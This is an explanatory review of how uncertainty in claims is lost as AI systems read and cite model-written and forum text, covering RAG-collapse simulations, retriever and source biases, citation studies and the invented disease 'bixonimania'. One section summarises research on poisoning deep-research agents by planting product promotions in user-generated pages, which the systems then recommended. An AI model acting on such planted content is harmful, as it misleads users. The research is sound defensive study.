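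A claim can also influence a model's answer when it comes with a warning that it is unreliable. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) studies this effect as models answer questions, without any training. In one test, the researchers gave two models 200 multiple-choice questions, along with another source's prediction and a statement of how reliable that source was. Both models shifted substantially towards the predicted answer even when the stated reliability was 25%, which is no better than chance with four options. They still did so at 0%, when they should have ruled that answer out.

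### Whether a model's hedges follow its own confidence

A model that loses the original poster's hedge in training could still add its own, which would help readers if it hedged claims for which it had weak evidence. But in earlier studies, preference training discouraged models from expressing uncertainty in their answers. In the ten-text example, this effect would raise u for every text that a model writes, whatever the corpus contains.

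Hedges that do appear may not mean the same thing each time. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests 13 models on 11 sets of questions, allowing for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but is consistent about it. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, with an instruction to use at most one epistemic marker per sentence when it is uncertain.
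2. The researchers have it answer the same question several more times.
3. Another model checks how many of the new answers contradict each sentence in the first. If two out of ten do, the model's internal confidence in that sentence is 0.8.
4. The researchers average these values over all the sentences with a given marker. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its average is 0.7.

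If a marker such as "probably" has a stable meaning, a model's average confidence when using it on one set of questions should predict its confidence when it uses the marker again. These predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within the same set, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on a different set. The error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5, but only from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reader who has worked out what "probably" means in a model's answers about history therefore can't assume it means the same in its answers about phones.

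Most models kept their markers in a similar order of confidence across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The rankings included the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without it, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, although it stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B. For many models, then, the presence of a hedge carries some information, but the choice between "possibly" and "probably" carries much less.

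Developers can train models to match their hedges more closely to their confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) presents a method that measures a model's confidence in each statement and adds a hedging phrase that matches it. The model then trains on these hedged answers, so it learns when to hedge without changing what it claims.

Recycled text creates a problem that this kind of training can't solve. Both papers treat a model as confident when its repeated answers agree, but repetition in the corpus can produce agreement without any new evidence. Suppose a model trains on one hedged guess about the battery and fifty restatements without the hedge. If it then gives the same answer ten times out of ten, a perfectly faithful hedging method would leave the answer unhedged. Nobody has measured how often this happens with real guesses, but model collapse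 would make it more likely, since a model with less varied output gives conflicting answers less often.

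## Simulations of models that retrieve text written by models

A model's answers can also become more alike without retraining when it retrieves pages based on its own earlier answers. Druck and Smith tested this effect, called RAG collapse, with 1,019 questions in August 2026.

### How the simulation works

Most of the questions asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in a city. The others asked for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Druck and Smith left out factual questions, which should get the same answer every time. For each question they collected web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited, then repeated four steps:

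1. The model answers the question ten times from the sources in its input.
2. It expands one or all of these answers into online articles.
3. The articles replace some of the sources or join them.
4. The model answers again from the new set.

The three designs differ in the third step. The rates below combine all the models and both kinds of question.

| Design | Change in each round | Maximum rounds | Simulations | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
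| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace All | Ten new articles replace all the sources | 10 | 158 | 13% | 89% |
| Replace One | One new article replaces one original source | 20 | 368 | 7% | 87% |
| Search | One new article joins a growing pool, and a search tool picks the ten best-matching passages | 30 | 1,002 | 8% | 75% |

A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. An advice question counted as collapsed when GPT-5.2 compared ten random pairs of answers and judged every pair to be paraphrases. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so this check would miss a single answer that differed from the rest about 8% of the time.

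Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. The Search design is the most realistic, because the original pages stay available and the new articles compete with them. It also had the lowest collapse rate. On the 158 questions that GPT-5.2 Chat answered in all three designs, 77% of the Search runs collapsed, compared with 89% for Replace All and 91% for Replace One. Collapse was not always permanent. In the largest Search experiment, with 742 comparison questions, 74% of the runs ended in collapse, but the answers were collapsed in only 60% of the rounds.

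Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed in most of their Replace One runs, though Gemini did so somewhat less often. Nobody has repeated the experiment on the newer models that have since replaced all of these.

In a control run without any new articles, Druck and Smith saw only the usual random variation between answers. This rules out that the answers converge simply because the model answers many times. A steady supply of articles by another model, or by people, might also narrow the answers, but Druck and Smith did not test that.

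### The Twitch streamers

One question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" Twitch is a site where people broadcast themselves live, mostly playing video games. GPT-5.2 gave ten different answers based on the original web pages. All ten named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie.

Druck and Smith then ran the Replace One design. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. xQc appeared in all ten, while Ninja, whom the first answers had often mentioned, appeared in none. When they ran the simulation for this question from the start nine times, different streamers remained each time, so the final list depends partly on chance.

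This randomness resembles the sampling error that causes model collapse in training, but it works faster because a model reads only about ten sources at a time. If two of ten answers mention Squeezie and one answer becomes an article, the article has an 80% chance of leaving Squeezie out. If it does, the next answers have one fewer source that might mention Squeezie.

Models also exaggerate majorities. A thing usually appeared in more of the ten answers than of the ten sources, and the number of answers levelled off once about five sources mentioned it. A streamer mentioned in half the sources could therefore appear in nearly every answer, and then in nearly every new article. Even things that all ten first answers mentioned dropped out by the end about 7–10% of the time.

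### The effect of one article

A single article had a surprisingly large effect. In the Replace One design, about 3% of comparison questions had collapsed before any replacement, and 23% had collapsed after one article replaced one of the five to ten sources. Replacing every source at once raised this only slightly further, to 29%. For advice questions, one article raised the rate from 21% to 51%.

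The model cited its own articles far more often than other sources. At this stage, the citation rate was 38.9% for articles it had written, 9.4% for original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated, and 7.4% for those the detector classed as human-written.

The model cited its own articles more often than their quality scores could explain. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and how directly it answered the question. The model's articles scored higher on most of them. But among the 193 sources with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited its own articles 2.9 times as often as the others (38.2% against 13.3%). In a regression that accounted for all eight scores, being written by the model itself added 26 percentage points to a source's citation rate, while being AI-generated added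 nothing.

Druck and Smith suggest that the model favours its own work, but they can't tell whether the style or the content of the articles causes this. An article made from the model's answer already combines material from the other sources, so it can support almost every sentence of the next answer. A score from 1 to 5 may not fully measure that advantage.

Studies that keep the content the same find little sign that models favour their own style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. In the product tests, models chose the model-written text 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. But they chose their own text only 1.9 points more often than expected, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment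 would probably have detected a five-point preference, but not one of two or three points.

In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rewrite human passages without changing the facts. Both models favoured the model-written versions when rating the passages' quality. When rating how suitable each passage was for answering a question, GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference, but Llama 2 still favoured model-written passages. Neither model had an overall preference for its own passages when it wrote the final answer.

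These studies used older models and different tasks, but they make the articles' content a more likely explanation than their style. If so, a user who rewords a model's answer may influence the model nearly as much as one who pastes it. Filtering out AI-generated pages, one remedy Druck and Smith propose, would not catch the reworded version.

### What the simulation leaves out

No new human writing enters any of the runs. On the real web, people would keep publishing pages about Twitch streamers, and new streamers would become popular. Fresh human text slows collapse in training and would probably slow it here too, but the simulation can't show by how much.

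Every article also enters the pool, however obscure the site that might publish it, and the search tool ranks passages only by how well they match the question. Druck and Smith removed the web addresses too, so the model couldn't favour a well-known site. Commercial search engines have more information for ranking pages. OpenAI told Axios, for the article *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, that it constantly refines its search indexing and ranking, and its products may already reduce the effect.

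Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a firm that advises companies on how to appear in AI search, as Axios points out. A finding that one article can change an answer suits that business. But they have published their raw data and tried to avoid some choices that would have inflated the result. For example, they dropped a version that used the answers directly as sources, without first turning them into articles, because the answers collapsed faster.

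### How model-written text displaces human text in search results

In the Search design, the search tool also returned more of the model's articles than their share of the pool would predict. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), an earlier simulation, examined this kind of displacement in detail. It began with a collection of human-written documents and 800 factual questions. Five models each answered every question, and their answers were added to the collection. In each later round, the models answered again with five retrieved documents as context, and the new answers were added too.

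When the collection held only five model-written texts per question, most of the search methods gave them the majority of the top five places. By the tenth round, human writing made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. This was partly because the collection then contained 50 model-written texts for each question, all written to answer it, which was enough to fill the top 50.

The answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but the retrieved documents changed. At first, the top five results for a question the models got wrong often included a correct document. By the tenth round they almost never did, while nearly all of the top five were correct for questions the models got right. Fewer than 1% of answers changed between right and wrong from one round to the next. An early mistake therefore tended to persist, and anyone who checked the top results would have found only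 documents that agreed with it.

Chen, He and colleagues also ran the simulation with false texts in place of the first set of answers. For each question, GPT-3.5 invented wrong answers, and all five models wrote a document in favour of one of them. On two of the four question sets, the models then gave that false answer more often than the correct one. Later rounds corrected only a little of the damage. The experiment simulated a hoax rather than a user's guess, but it shows that later answers can keep a false claim going after its source has stopped adding texts.

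Another version of the simulation used stronger models as the rounds went on. Answers to one set of questions became more accurate, but human text still fell from 78% to 6% of the top five results.

In a more recent test, *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) used web pages that Google had returned for 1,000 questions. GPT-5 nano combined several of these pages into new articles designed to rank well, and the researchers added up to 20 articles to the ten original pages for each question. When the articles made up 67% of the pool, they took about 80% of the top ten places. Answer accuracy stayed close to its original 68%. GPT-5 nano wrote every article from the original pages and none of the answers went back into the pool, so the test covered only the displacement of original pages, which is one part of the loop.

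### Three models with one database

Different models can also become more like each other. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, gave small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared database of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the database and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin. Each model's sentence then joined the database, so the share of model-written text after t steps was

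3t / (20 + 3t)

This share passes one half after seven steps and reaches 90% after 60.

Wang and colleagues measured how far apart the models' answers were in meaning, and the distance fell from over 20 to about 5. At the first step, Llama predicted that Bitcoin's price would stay near $30,000 while the market waited for a decision on interest rates, and DeepSeek named companies adopting cryptocurrencies. By the end, all three models wrote almost the same sentence about mainstream adoption, regulation and volatility.

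The database returned texts at random, so convergence does not require a search tool that favours model-written text. But the models also read more texts as the experiment went on, from ten to about 100. Two large random samples from one database resemble each other more than two small ones do, which might have made the answers more alike even without feedback. A run with an equally large database of human posts would separate the two effects.

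The sample answers are among the few in this research that show how certainty changes, and they show no clear rise. Llama's first answer gave a specific price but hedged it with "is expected to". The final sentences say that Bitcoin's prospects "suggest", "indicate" or "are marked by" growing adoption. A vaguer claim that is harder to disprove replaced the specific prediction and its hedge.

### Which pages search tools favour

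Whether a model receives a post or its restatement depends on the retriever, the program that scores how well each passage matches a query. Huang, Bi and colleagues (*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human passages with model-written versions of the same content. The five retrievers trained on examples that people had marked as relevant to a query favoured model-written passages in almost every collection. The other eight gave mixed results, and some clearly favoured human writing.

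When Huang and colleagues trained three of the eight on such examples, all three shifted towards model-written text. This is probably because passages marked as relevant and text written by models both tend to be fluent and predictable, so a retriever can learn to score passages higher for those qualities as well as for relevance. But predictability has a tiny effect on any one score. The correlations between a passage's score and the unpredictability of its text are about −0.02 to −0.03.

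A smooth restatement of the battery guess might therefore rank above the original, which was hedged with "not sure, but I think". But Huang and colleagues did not test the effect of hedging, and they used research software, not commercial search engines.

### How models choose between conflicting sources

If a search returns both the guess and its restatement, the model's answer depends on how much weight it gives each. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, attributed to invented sources. The models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over named individuals and social media users, so a forum post should rank low.

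Repetition reversed it. Schuster and colleagues compared a government source with social media in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift from the original preference |
| --- | --- |
| Twice, each time from a different user | 34 points |
| Twice, both times from the same user | 30 points |
| Once, with two users named as its sources | 6 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media claim. A second copy from the same user had almost as much effect as a copy from a different user. Naming a second user without repeating the text had little effect. The models were evidently responding more to repeated text than to the number of people who posted it. Circular reporting produces this kind of repetition. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't remove it.

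Newer pages may also have an advantage. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), a test of conflicting evidence, found that models follow the date of a source more consistently than a statement of how reliable it is. In the invented battery example, the flat warning from 22 August is newer than the hedged guess from 3 March.

The closest evidence on confident wording comes from Kwon's tests with the fictional employee Alice, where the word "probably" made models more cautious. Models acted on a flat statement about her role just as often with a forged official source as without one. Schuster and colleagues found that sources do matter, but their models had two claims to compare, while Kwon's had only one. When Kwon added a reliable staff directory that contradicted the false note, the three models in that test made no wrong decisions. A second source can therefore correct a false claim if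 it isn't a copy of the first.

None of these experiments makes a model choose between two web pages that state the same claim, one with hedging and one without. *MillStone* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that relevance to the question mattered most to whether a model accepted a piece of evidence, and that adding statistics and quotations raised a page's rank in AI search. These findings suggest that a post that says "battery life fell by 15%" would have an advantage over one that says "I think it drains faster", even if both owners were guessing.

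### What a test of lost hedges would need

RAG collapse measures the variety of answers, which can change independently of their certainty. Answers can collapse and still keep their hedges, as when all ten say that an update "might" drain the battery. They can also lose their hedges without collapsing, if each states a different guess as fact. A judge looking for paraphrases could also treat "might drain" and "drains" as the same answer, much as the similarity score in the study of hospital notes did.

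A test of hedges could use the Search design with several changes:

1. Start with pages that make the same claim with and without a hedge, and keep length and style as similar as possible.
2. Score each claim's certainty in the source, the answer and the article, using a judge like the one in Belem and colleagues' rewriting experiments. This would show whether hedges disappear when the model answers or when it expands the answer for publication.
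3. Vary who wrote the articles: the same model, another model or a person. Otherwise, a preference for confident wording would be hard to distinguish from a preference for the model's own answers.
4. Add new human posts in every round, some of them hedged, and compare different amounts.
5. Run a parallel version in which outside articles of similar length take the place of the model's own, as Liu did with simulated communities.

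The instructions for the second step also need to change, because Druck and Smith's instruction to leave the answer unchanged could preserve some hedges that an ordinary user would drop. People who repeat an answer on a forum receive no such instruction, so the most realistic version would have them write the posts themselves.

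## Measurements of where AI search gets its answers

A guess on a public page can influence an AI search product only if the product reads that kind of page. Outsiders can't see everything a commercial product reads, but they can count the pages it cites.

### How often AI search cites public posts

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) gives the most detailed count of the sources AI search uses. The Cornell Tech researchers tested "deep research" systems, which run many searches for one question and write a report with citations.

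The researchers began with 230 questions that people often answer on forums and that could do harm if answered badly, such as how to cancel a cable contract or which dating app to use. GPT-5.1 reworded each question ten times. Filling in different cities and products brought the total to 4,334, of which the researchers tested 176 to save money. These fell into 11 topic groups. The researchers counted a page as user-generated if it was on Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium or Quora.

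| System | User-generated share of citations | Citations counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OmniThink | 18.9% | 81 of 428 |
| STORM | 18.6% | 924 of 4,956 |
| Co-STORM | 16.9% | 329 of 1,945 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 12.1% | 623 of 5,157 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.4% | 3 of 748 |

Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink are open research systems. In this test, all three searched Google through the same service and wrote with GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models than the versions tested. Reddit was the largest user-generated source in every system except OpenAI's, with 47–73% of citations to user-generated sources.

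The shares are probably too high for an average question, because the researchers chose topics that people discuss on forums. They could also be too low for these topics, because the list has only eight platforms. For example, the battery guess would count if its author had posted it on Reddit, but not if they had posted it on the phone maker's own forum. Zhang and colleagues also cite Mochizuki and colleagues, who found that 7–30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easy for outsiders to change.

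OpenAI's system cited mostly established media, government sites and official product pages. Zhang and colleagues think it probably filters its sources, but it may still read forum posts without citing them. Established media can also pass on a guess, as the press did with the story of a bug in *Civilization*. An answer with a low share of forum citations may therefore still contain guesses from forums.

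Press coverage made the results sound broader than they were. According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, these systems cite user-generated content in "roughly half of all queries", and such content makes up nearly a quarter of all citations. The first figure probably comes from the paper's statement that systems retrieved individual pages for "up to 48%" of the questions in a topic group. The second probably comes from OmniThink, where 23.4% of the pages retrieved, but only 18.9% of those cited, were user-generated. The article seems to have reported the highest values as if they applied generally, much like the overly broad summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied.

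The open systems also usually got only the search engine's snippet of each Reddit thread, about 25 words, because Reddit blocks the simple page requests they make. The ten-word battery guess, including its hedge, would fit in a snippet, but a warning a few sentences later might not.

### The same pages for related questions

Systems often returned to the same user-generated pages. Zhang and colleagues called a page recurring if a system retrieved it for at least two questions in one topic group. STORM had 163 such pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. Gemini also reused sources, citing one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity, a cable and internet service, for 19 of the 22 questions on that topic.

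The overlap depends on the topic. STORM had 48 recurring user-generated pages on cancelling Xfinity but only one on weight-loss supplements, where official health sites may dominate the results. Some of the overlap comes from the study design, because many questions in a group are rewordings of each other. But real users also word the same question differently, so a guess in a popular thread could reach many of them.

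Asking a different system may not help much, because two systems can agree simply by reading the same thread. STORM and OmniThink work quite differently, yet they shared 23 recurring pages, probably because both searched Google.

This repetition also makes manipulation easier. When Zhang and colleagues simulated adding short promotions for invented products to user-generated pages, the open systems often recommended those products in their reports.

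### AI-written pages among ChatGPT's sources

The number of cited pages written by AI also matters, because models' answers can become posts that models later cite. Druck and Smith collected the pages that ChatGPT cited when answering their comparison and advice questions and ran them through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-written.

| Questions | January 2026 | June 2026 |
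| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| Advice | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| All | 38.9% | 42.7% |

The overall share rose by less than the share for either type of question, so advice questions, which lead to fewer AI-written pages, must have supplied more of the cited pages in June than in January.

The margins of error are only about one percentage point for the overall figures, but they cover only the chance involved in sampling pages. They don't cover mistakes by the detector. If a detector correctly flags a share s of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a share f of human-written ones, then

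true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If s were 90% and f were 10%, the true share in June would be about 41%, close to the reported figure. With the same s, it would be 32% if f were 20% and 46% if f were 2%. These error rates are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the detector.

The rise in the share is more reliable than the share itself, provided the detector made the same kinds of mistake in both months. With s at 90% and f at 20%, the share would still have grown from 27% to 32%. But if people increasingly write like chatbots, for instance because they read a lot of chatbot text, f could rise and make the growth look larger than it was.

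Druck and Smith also counted pages that GPTZero labelled "Mixed", so a page that a person wrote and a model polished could count as AI-generated. If someone carefully reworded a chatbot's answer, the page could count as human-written. The figures don't identify which model wrote a page or what evidence it used. They can't measure how many pages repeat ChatGPT's own earlier answers, which is the condition for RAG collapse.

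### Sudden changes in Reddit's share

Measurements of AI search's sources can go out of date quickly. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from about 10% to about 2% in September 2025. Other trackers gave very different numbers, such as the fall from nearly 60% to roughly 10% of sampled answers described by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm.

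These figures may describe the same change, because one is a share of citations and the other appears to be a share of answers. For example, if a typical answer cited six pages, at most one of them from Reddit, then Reddit would receive 10% of all citations when 60% of answers cited it, and just under 2% when 10% did.

Analysts proposed two main explanations for the fall:

- **A change at Google.** Around 10 September, Google removed a setting that let programs request 100 search results at once. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* describes an argument by Kevin Indig, a marketing adviser, that companies selling search results to OpenAI could no longer easily reach the lower-ranked results, where Reddit threads often appear. Indig considered this likely but not certain.
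- **A change at OpenAI.** Semrush, a marketing software company, doubted that Google's change alone could explain such a large fall. It suggested that ChatGPT may have deliberately reduced its use of sources it had cited heavily.

Citations of Wikipedia fell from above 55% to below 20% of sampled answers at about the same time, according to Stan Ventures. This drop seems to fit the second explanation better, because Wikipedia articles often rank near the top of Google's results and should have been less affected by the loss of lower-ranked results. But both changes could have contributed, and OpenAI gave no public explanation.

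Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell again in August 2026. Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI citations, found that the share was 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August and 0.52% from 14 to 17 August.

On 8 August, ChatGPT had begun to restrict many more of its background searches to a single website, and the share of such searches rose from 0.37% to 16.8% in one day. Reddit's share fell that day from nearly 4% to about 2.5%, but the larger drop came six days later, when single-site searches had already levelled off. Search Engine Journal therefore doubts that these searches explain the whole fall. Promptwatch could not rule out an error in its data collection. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that he tried to find out whether OpenAI had told ChatGPT to avoid Reddit, but did not succeed.

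A site's share of citations also doesn't show changes in how many pages ChatGPT cites. Promptwatch's *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3* (2026) records that the average number of sources per answer fell around the release of GPT-5.3 on 4 March 2026. A site that kept the same share would have received fewer citations, and each remaining source could have had more influence on the answer.

For someone who posted a guess on Reddit, these decisions may matter more than the wording of the post. If Promptwatch's data are right, ChatGPT was about seven times as likely to cite Reddit in July as in mid-August. But the guess could still affect answers through training, or through pages that ChatGPT reads without citing.

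### Licences and closed pages

Contracts also determine which companies can read forum posts. Reddit's licensing deals with OpenAI and Google are reportedly worth about $60–70 million each, according to Klonick and DiResta. Investors had hoped for more deals, and Reddit's shares fell 21% when it announced none with its second-quarter results, according to the Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* reports that Reddit may give up the Google deal to stop Google from answering questions with Reddit users' discussions.

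Reddit is also closing the free routes to its posts. It planned to end its RSS feeds, which send new posts to other programs, in November 2026, and its older public data interface by March 2027. It will keep its existing agreements (MediaPost, 2026, *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements*). In late October it announced that it would require users to log in. The first tests will be outside the United States (Bell, 2026, *Reddit will force users to log in as AI is killing search traffic*), and the homepage will stay open to everyone (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*).

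These changes could make it harder to notice when a hedge has been dropped. A company without a licence might lose access to the original post but still find blogs and news articles that repeat the claim, perhaps without the "not sure". If a company has a licence, it could still link to the post, but readers without an account might only reach a login page. Researchers comparing AI answers with the original comments would have the same problem.

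### What an unsupported citation hides

A citation helps a reader check a claim only if the cited page contains it. Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested this for Google's AI Overviews at the request of *The New York Times*. It used SimpleQA, a collection of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers, and ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The test had four steps:

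1. A program searched Google for each question and saved the AI Overview and its links.
2. It collected the passages that the links pointed to. Oumi left out overviews for which it couldn't find them.
3. GPT-5 judged whether the overview gave the correct answer.
4. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the passages supported each claim in the overview.

In the second round, about 91% of the overviews were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. A third of individual claims had no support in the cited passages. Accuracy improved after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

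An overview counted as correct (91%) if it answered the question, but as fully supported (39%) only if the passages backed every claim in it, including any extra details. One unsupported aside was therefore enough to fail an otherwise well-sourced answer. If each claim had a 67% chance of support, independently of the others, an overview with two claims would be fully supported only 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67).

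Oumi may also have missed some support. It gave its judge only the linked passages and the page's title and address, so the judge would have missed a supporting sentence elsewhere on the page. Google's model may have used sources that the overview didn't list. Oumi checked HallOumi++ by hand on only 25 correct overviews and found few mistakes. According to The Decoder, Google said the study had "serious holes" and objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for.

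Oumi did not measure hedges, but its results show why they are hard to trace. Suppose an AI Overview states, "The update drains the battery." What a reader can learn from the link depends on the page behind it:

- **The original post from March.** The reader can see "not sure, but I think" and notice that the overview dropped it.
- **A later post that repeats the guess as fact.** The page supports the claim, so the overview would pass Oumi's test. The hedge disappeared before the overview's model read the page, and nothing on the page reveals this.
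- **The phone maker's notes on the update, which don't mention the battery.** The reader finds neither the claim nor the hedge. A reader who doesn't click sees a link to the manufacturer beside a forum user's guess and may think the manufacturer confirmed it.

For about a third of the claims in Oumi's test, the cited passages did not support the claim, as in the last case. A reader could not tell from those passages whether the model had dropped a hedge, relied on another page or invented the claim.

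A test of whether a page supports a claim can miss that the page hedged it, as the similarity score did in the study of hospital notes. HallOumi++ might catch this with its "embellishment" label, but Oumi doesn't report how often HallOumi++ used it. SimpleQA is also a poor test for guesses, because its questions have settled answers that writers seldom need to hedge.

Google often cited social media even for these factual questions. Facebook was the second most common site among the 5,380 sources it cited, and Reddit was the fourth. Google cited Facebook in 5% of its correct answers and 7% of its incorrect ones, so a Facebook citation is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong.

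### Leaving out forum posts

The simplest way to keep forum guesses out of AI search is to block forums. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by removing every result from the eight user-generated platforms and repeating all 176 questions. This prevents manipulation through those platforms, but the system did not search for replacements, so the average number of different pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and citations per report fell from 14.9 to 12.9.

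The reports became slightly worse, with their average score falling from 4.30 to 4.26. Another model had scored them from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The sources also became a little more alike. The loss in quality may be larger than the scores suggest, because they mainly reflect how well a model writes and may not fall when first-hand experience is missing. For example, a forum may be the only source on a phone fault that only owners have noticed so far.

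Blocking forums removes both hedged and unhedged posts, but a blog that repeated a forum user's guess as fact would remain. This could leave the model with only the more certain version of the claim.

A system could instead have a model check each passage for signs of manipulation. Checking only user-generated passages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls in the open systems, and checking every page would add 33–61%. But a sincere guess isn't manipulation, so a good check would let it through. Filters that need less computation and remove unusual or clumsy writing would make things worse, because genuine posts scored as more unusual than planted ones in the researchers' tests.

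Triedman told 404 Media that AI systems in effect rely on forum moderators and Wikipedia editors to judge what is trustworthy. Moderators remove spam and abuse, but they don't check how certain a claim is, and most forums allow guesses such as "I think the update drains the battery."

### Labels on forum posts

Labels could let AI search keep forum posts while showing readers that they are forum posts. On 6 May 2026 Google announced that its AI answers would include previews of public discussions and social media posts, with links that show a creator's name, handle or community. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) includes the example of quotes from a photography forum about how to photograph the northern lights. Quoting a post should preserve its hedge better than paraphrasing it, provided the quotation includes the hedge. Naming the community also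 tells readers something about who wrote the post, which AI answers tend to omit.

Google has also introduced labels for "preferred sources" and is showing its "highly cited" label on more search results, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026), but these labels give readers less information about the evidence. Treating citations as a sign of quality is risky because a claim can gather hundreds of thousands of citation paths from very little data, as Greenberg's study of muscle disease shows. None of these labels, as Google describes them, shows when someone wrote a comment or how sure the writer was.

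The title above the quotations can also change how a reader takes them. Google's title for the new section varies with the question. It may be "Community Perspectives", but MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026) points out that it is "Expert Advice" in some of Google's own screenshots. Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice* describes a sample that includes quotes from Reddit, other forums and blogs. Under the title "Expert Advice", Google could quote "not sure, but I think the update drains the battery" word for word and still present an unsure phone owner as an expert.

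## Planted claims and real incidents in public AI systems

Citation counts show which sites an AI search product reads, but not what happens to a particular claim. To trace a claim, an observer has to know when it first appeared and how its author worded it. An ordinary guess is hard to trace because many people could make it independently, as when phone owners decide that an update drains the battery. A made-up name is much easier to trace because every later page that uses it must go back to the same invention.

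### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up the disease "bixonimania" to show students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. In March 2024 she published two posts on the blogging site Medium describing it as a condition in which blue light darkens the skin around the eyes. Two preprints, papers that no journal had reviewed, followed on the academic network SciProfiles, according to aicentral's *Bixonimania*.

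The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the university did not exist, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. One paper stated, "This entire paper is made up." In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she had expected at least a human reader to notice.

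Chatbots were repeating the claim by April 2024. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a 2026 report in *Nature*, quotes Microsoft's Copilot: "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition." Google's Gemini answered that bixonimania "is a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light". ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition. Neither quoted answer contains a hedge, and "relatively rare" suggests that the condition's prevalence has been measured.

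Some of these answers were replies to questions that named bixonimania and so already implied that it exists. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled out other conditions and mentioned long hours at a screen, so few patients would have come across it by chance.

She presents the experiment mainly as a test of training data, particularly Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. But the answers appeared less than two months after the first post, and developers usually need longer than that to collect data, train a model and release it. The early answers therefore probably came through web search.

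It is also unclear whether the chatbots' input included the warnings. A system that retrieved only a blog post, or only the opening of a preprint, might not have received them. The experiment does show that an invented disease can get from a few obscure pages into a chatbot's answer.

The disease appeared in a medical journal in November 2024. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM). Their discussion of screen time describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and adds that research on the mechanism is under way.

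On the seven-level scale that Sumner and colleagues used for health news, the journal's "linked to" is an ambiguous claim, while Gemini's "caused by" is an unconditional one. The journal's wording is more careful, but only about blue light's role in the disease. Readers would not learn from it that the disease itself is in doubt.

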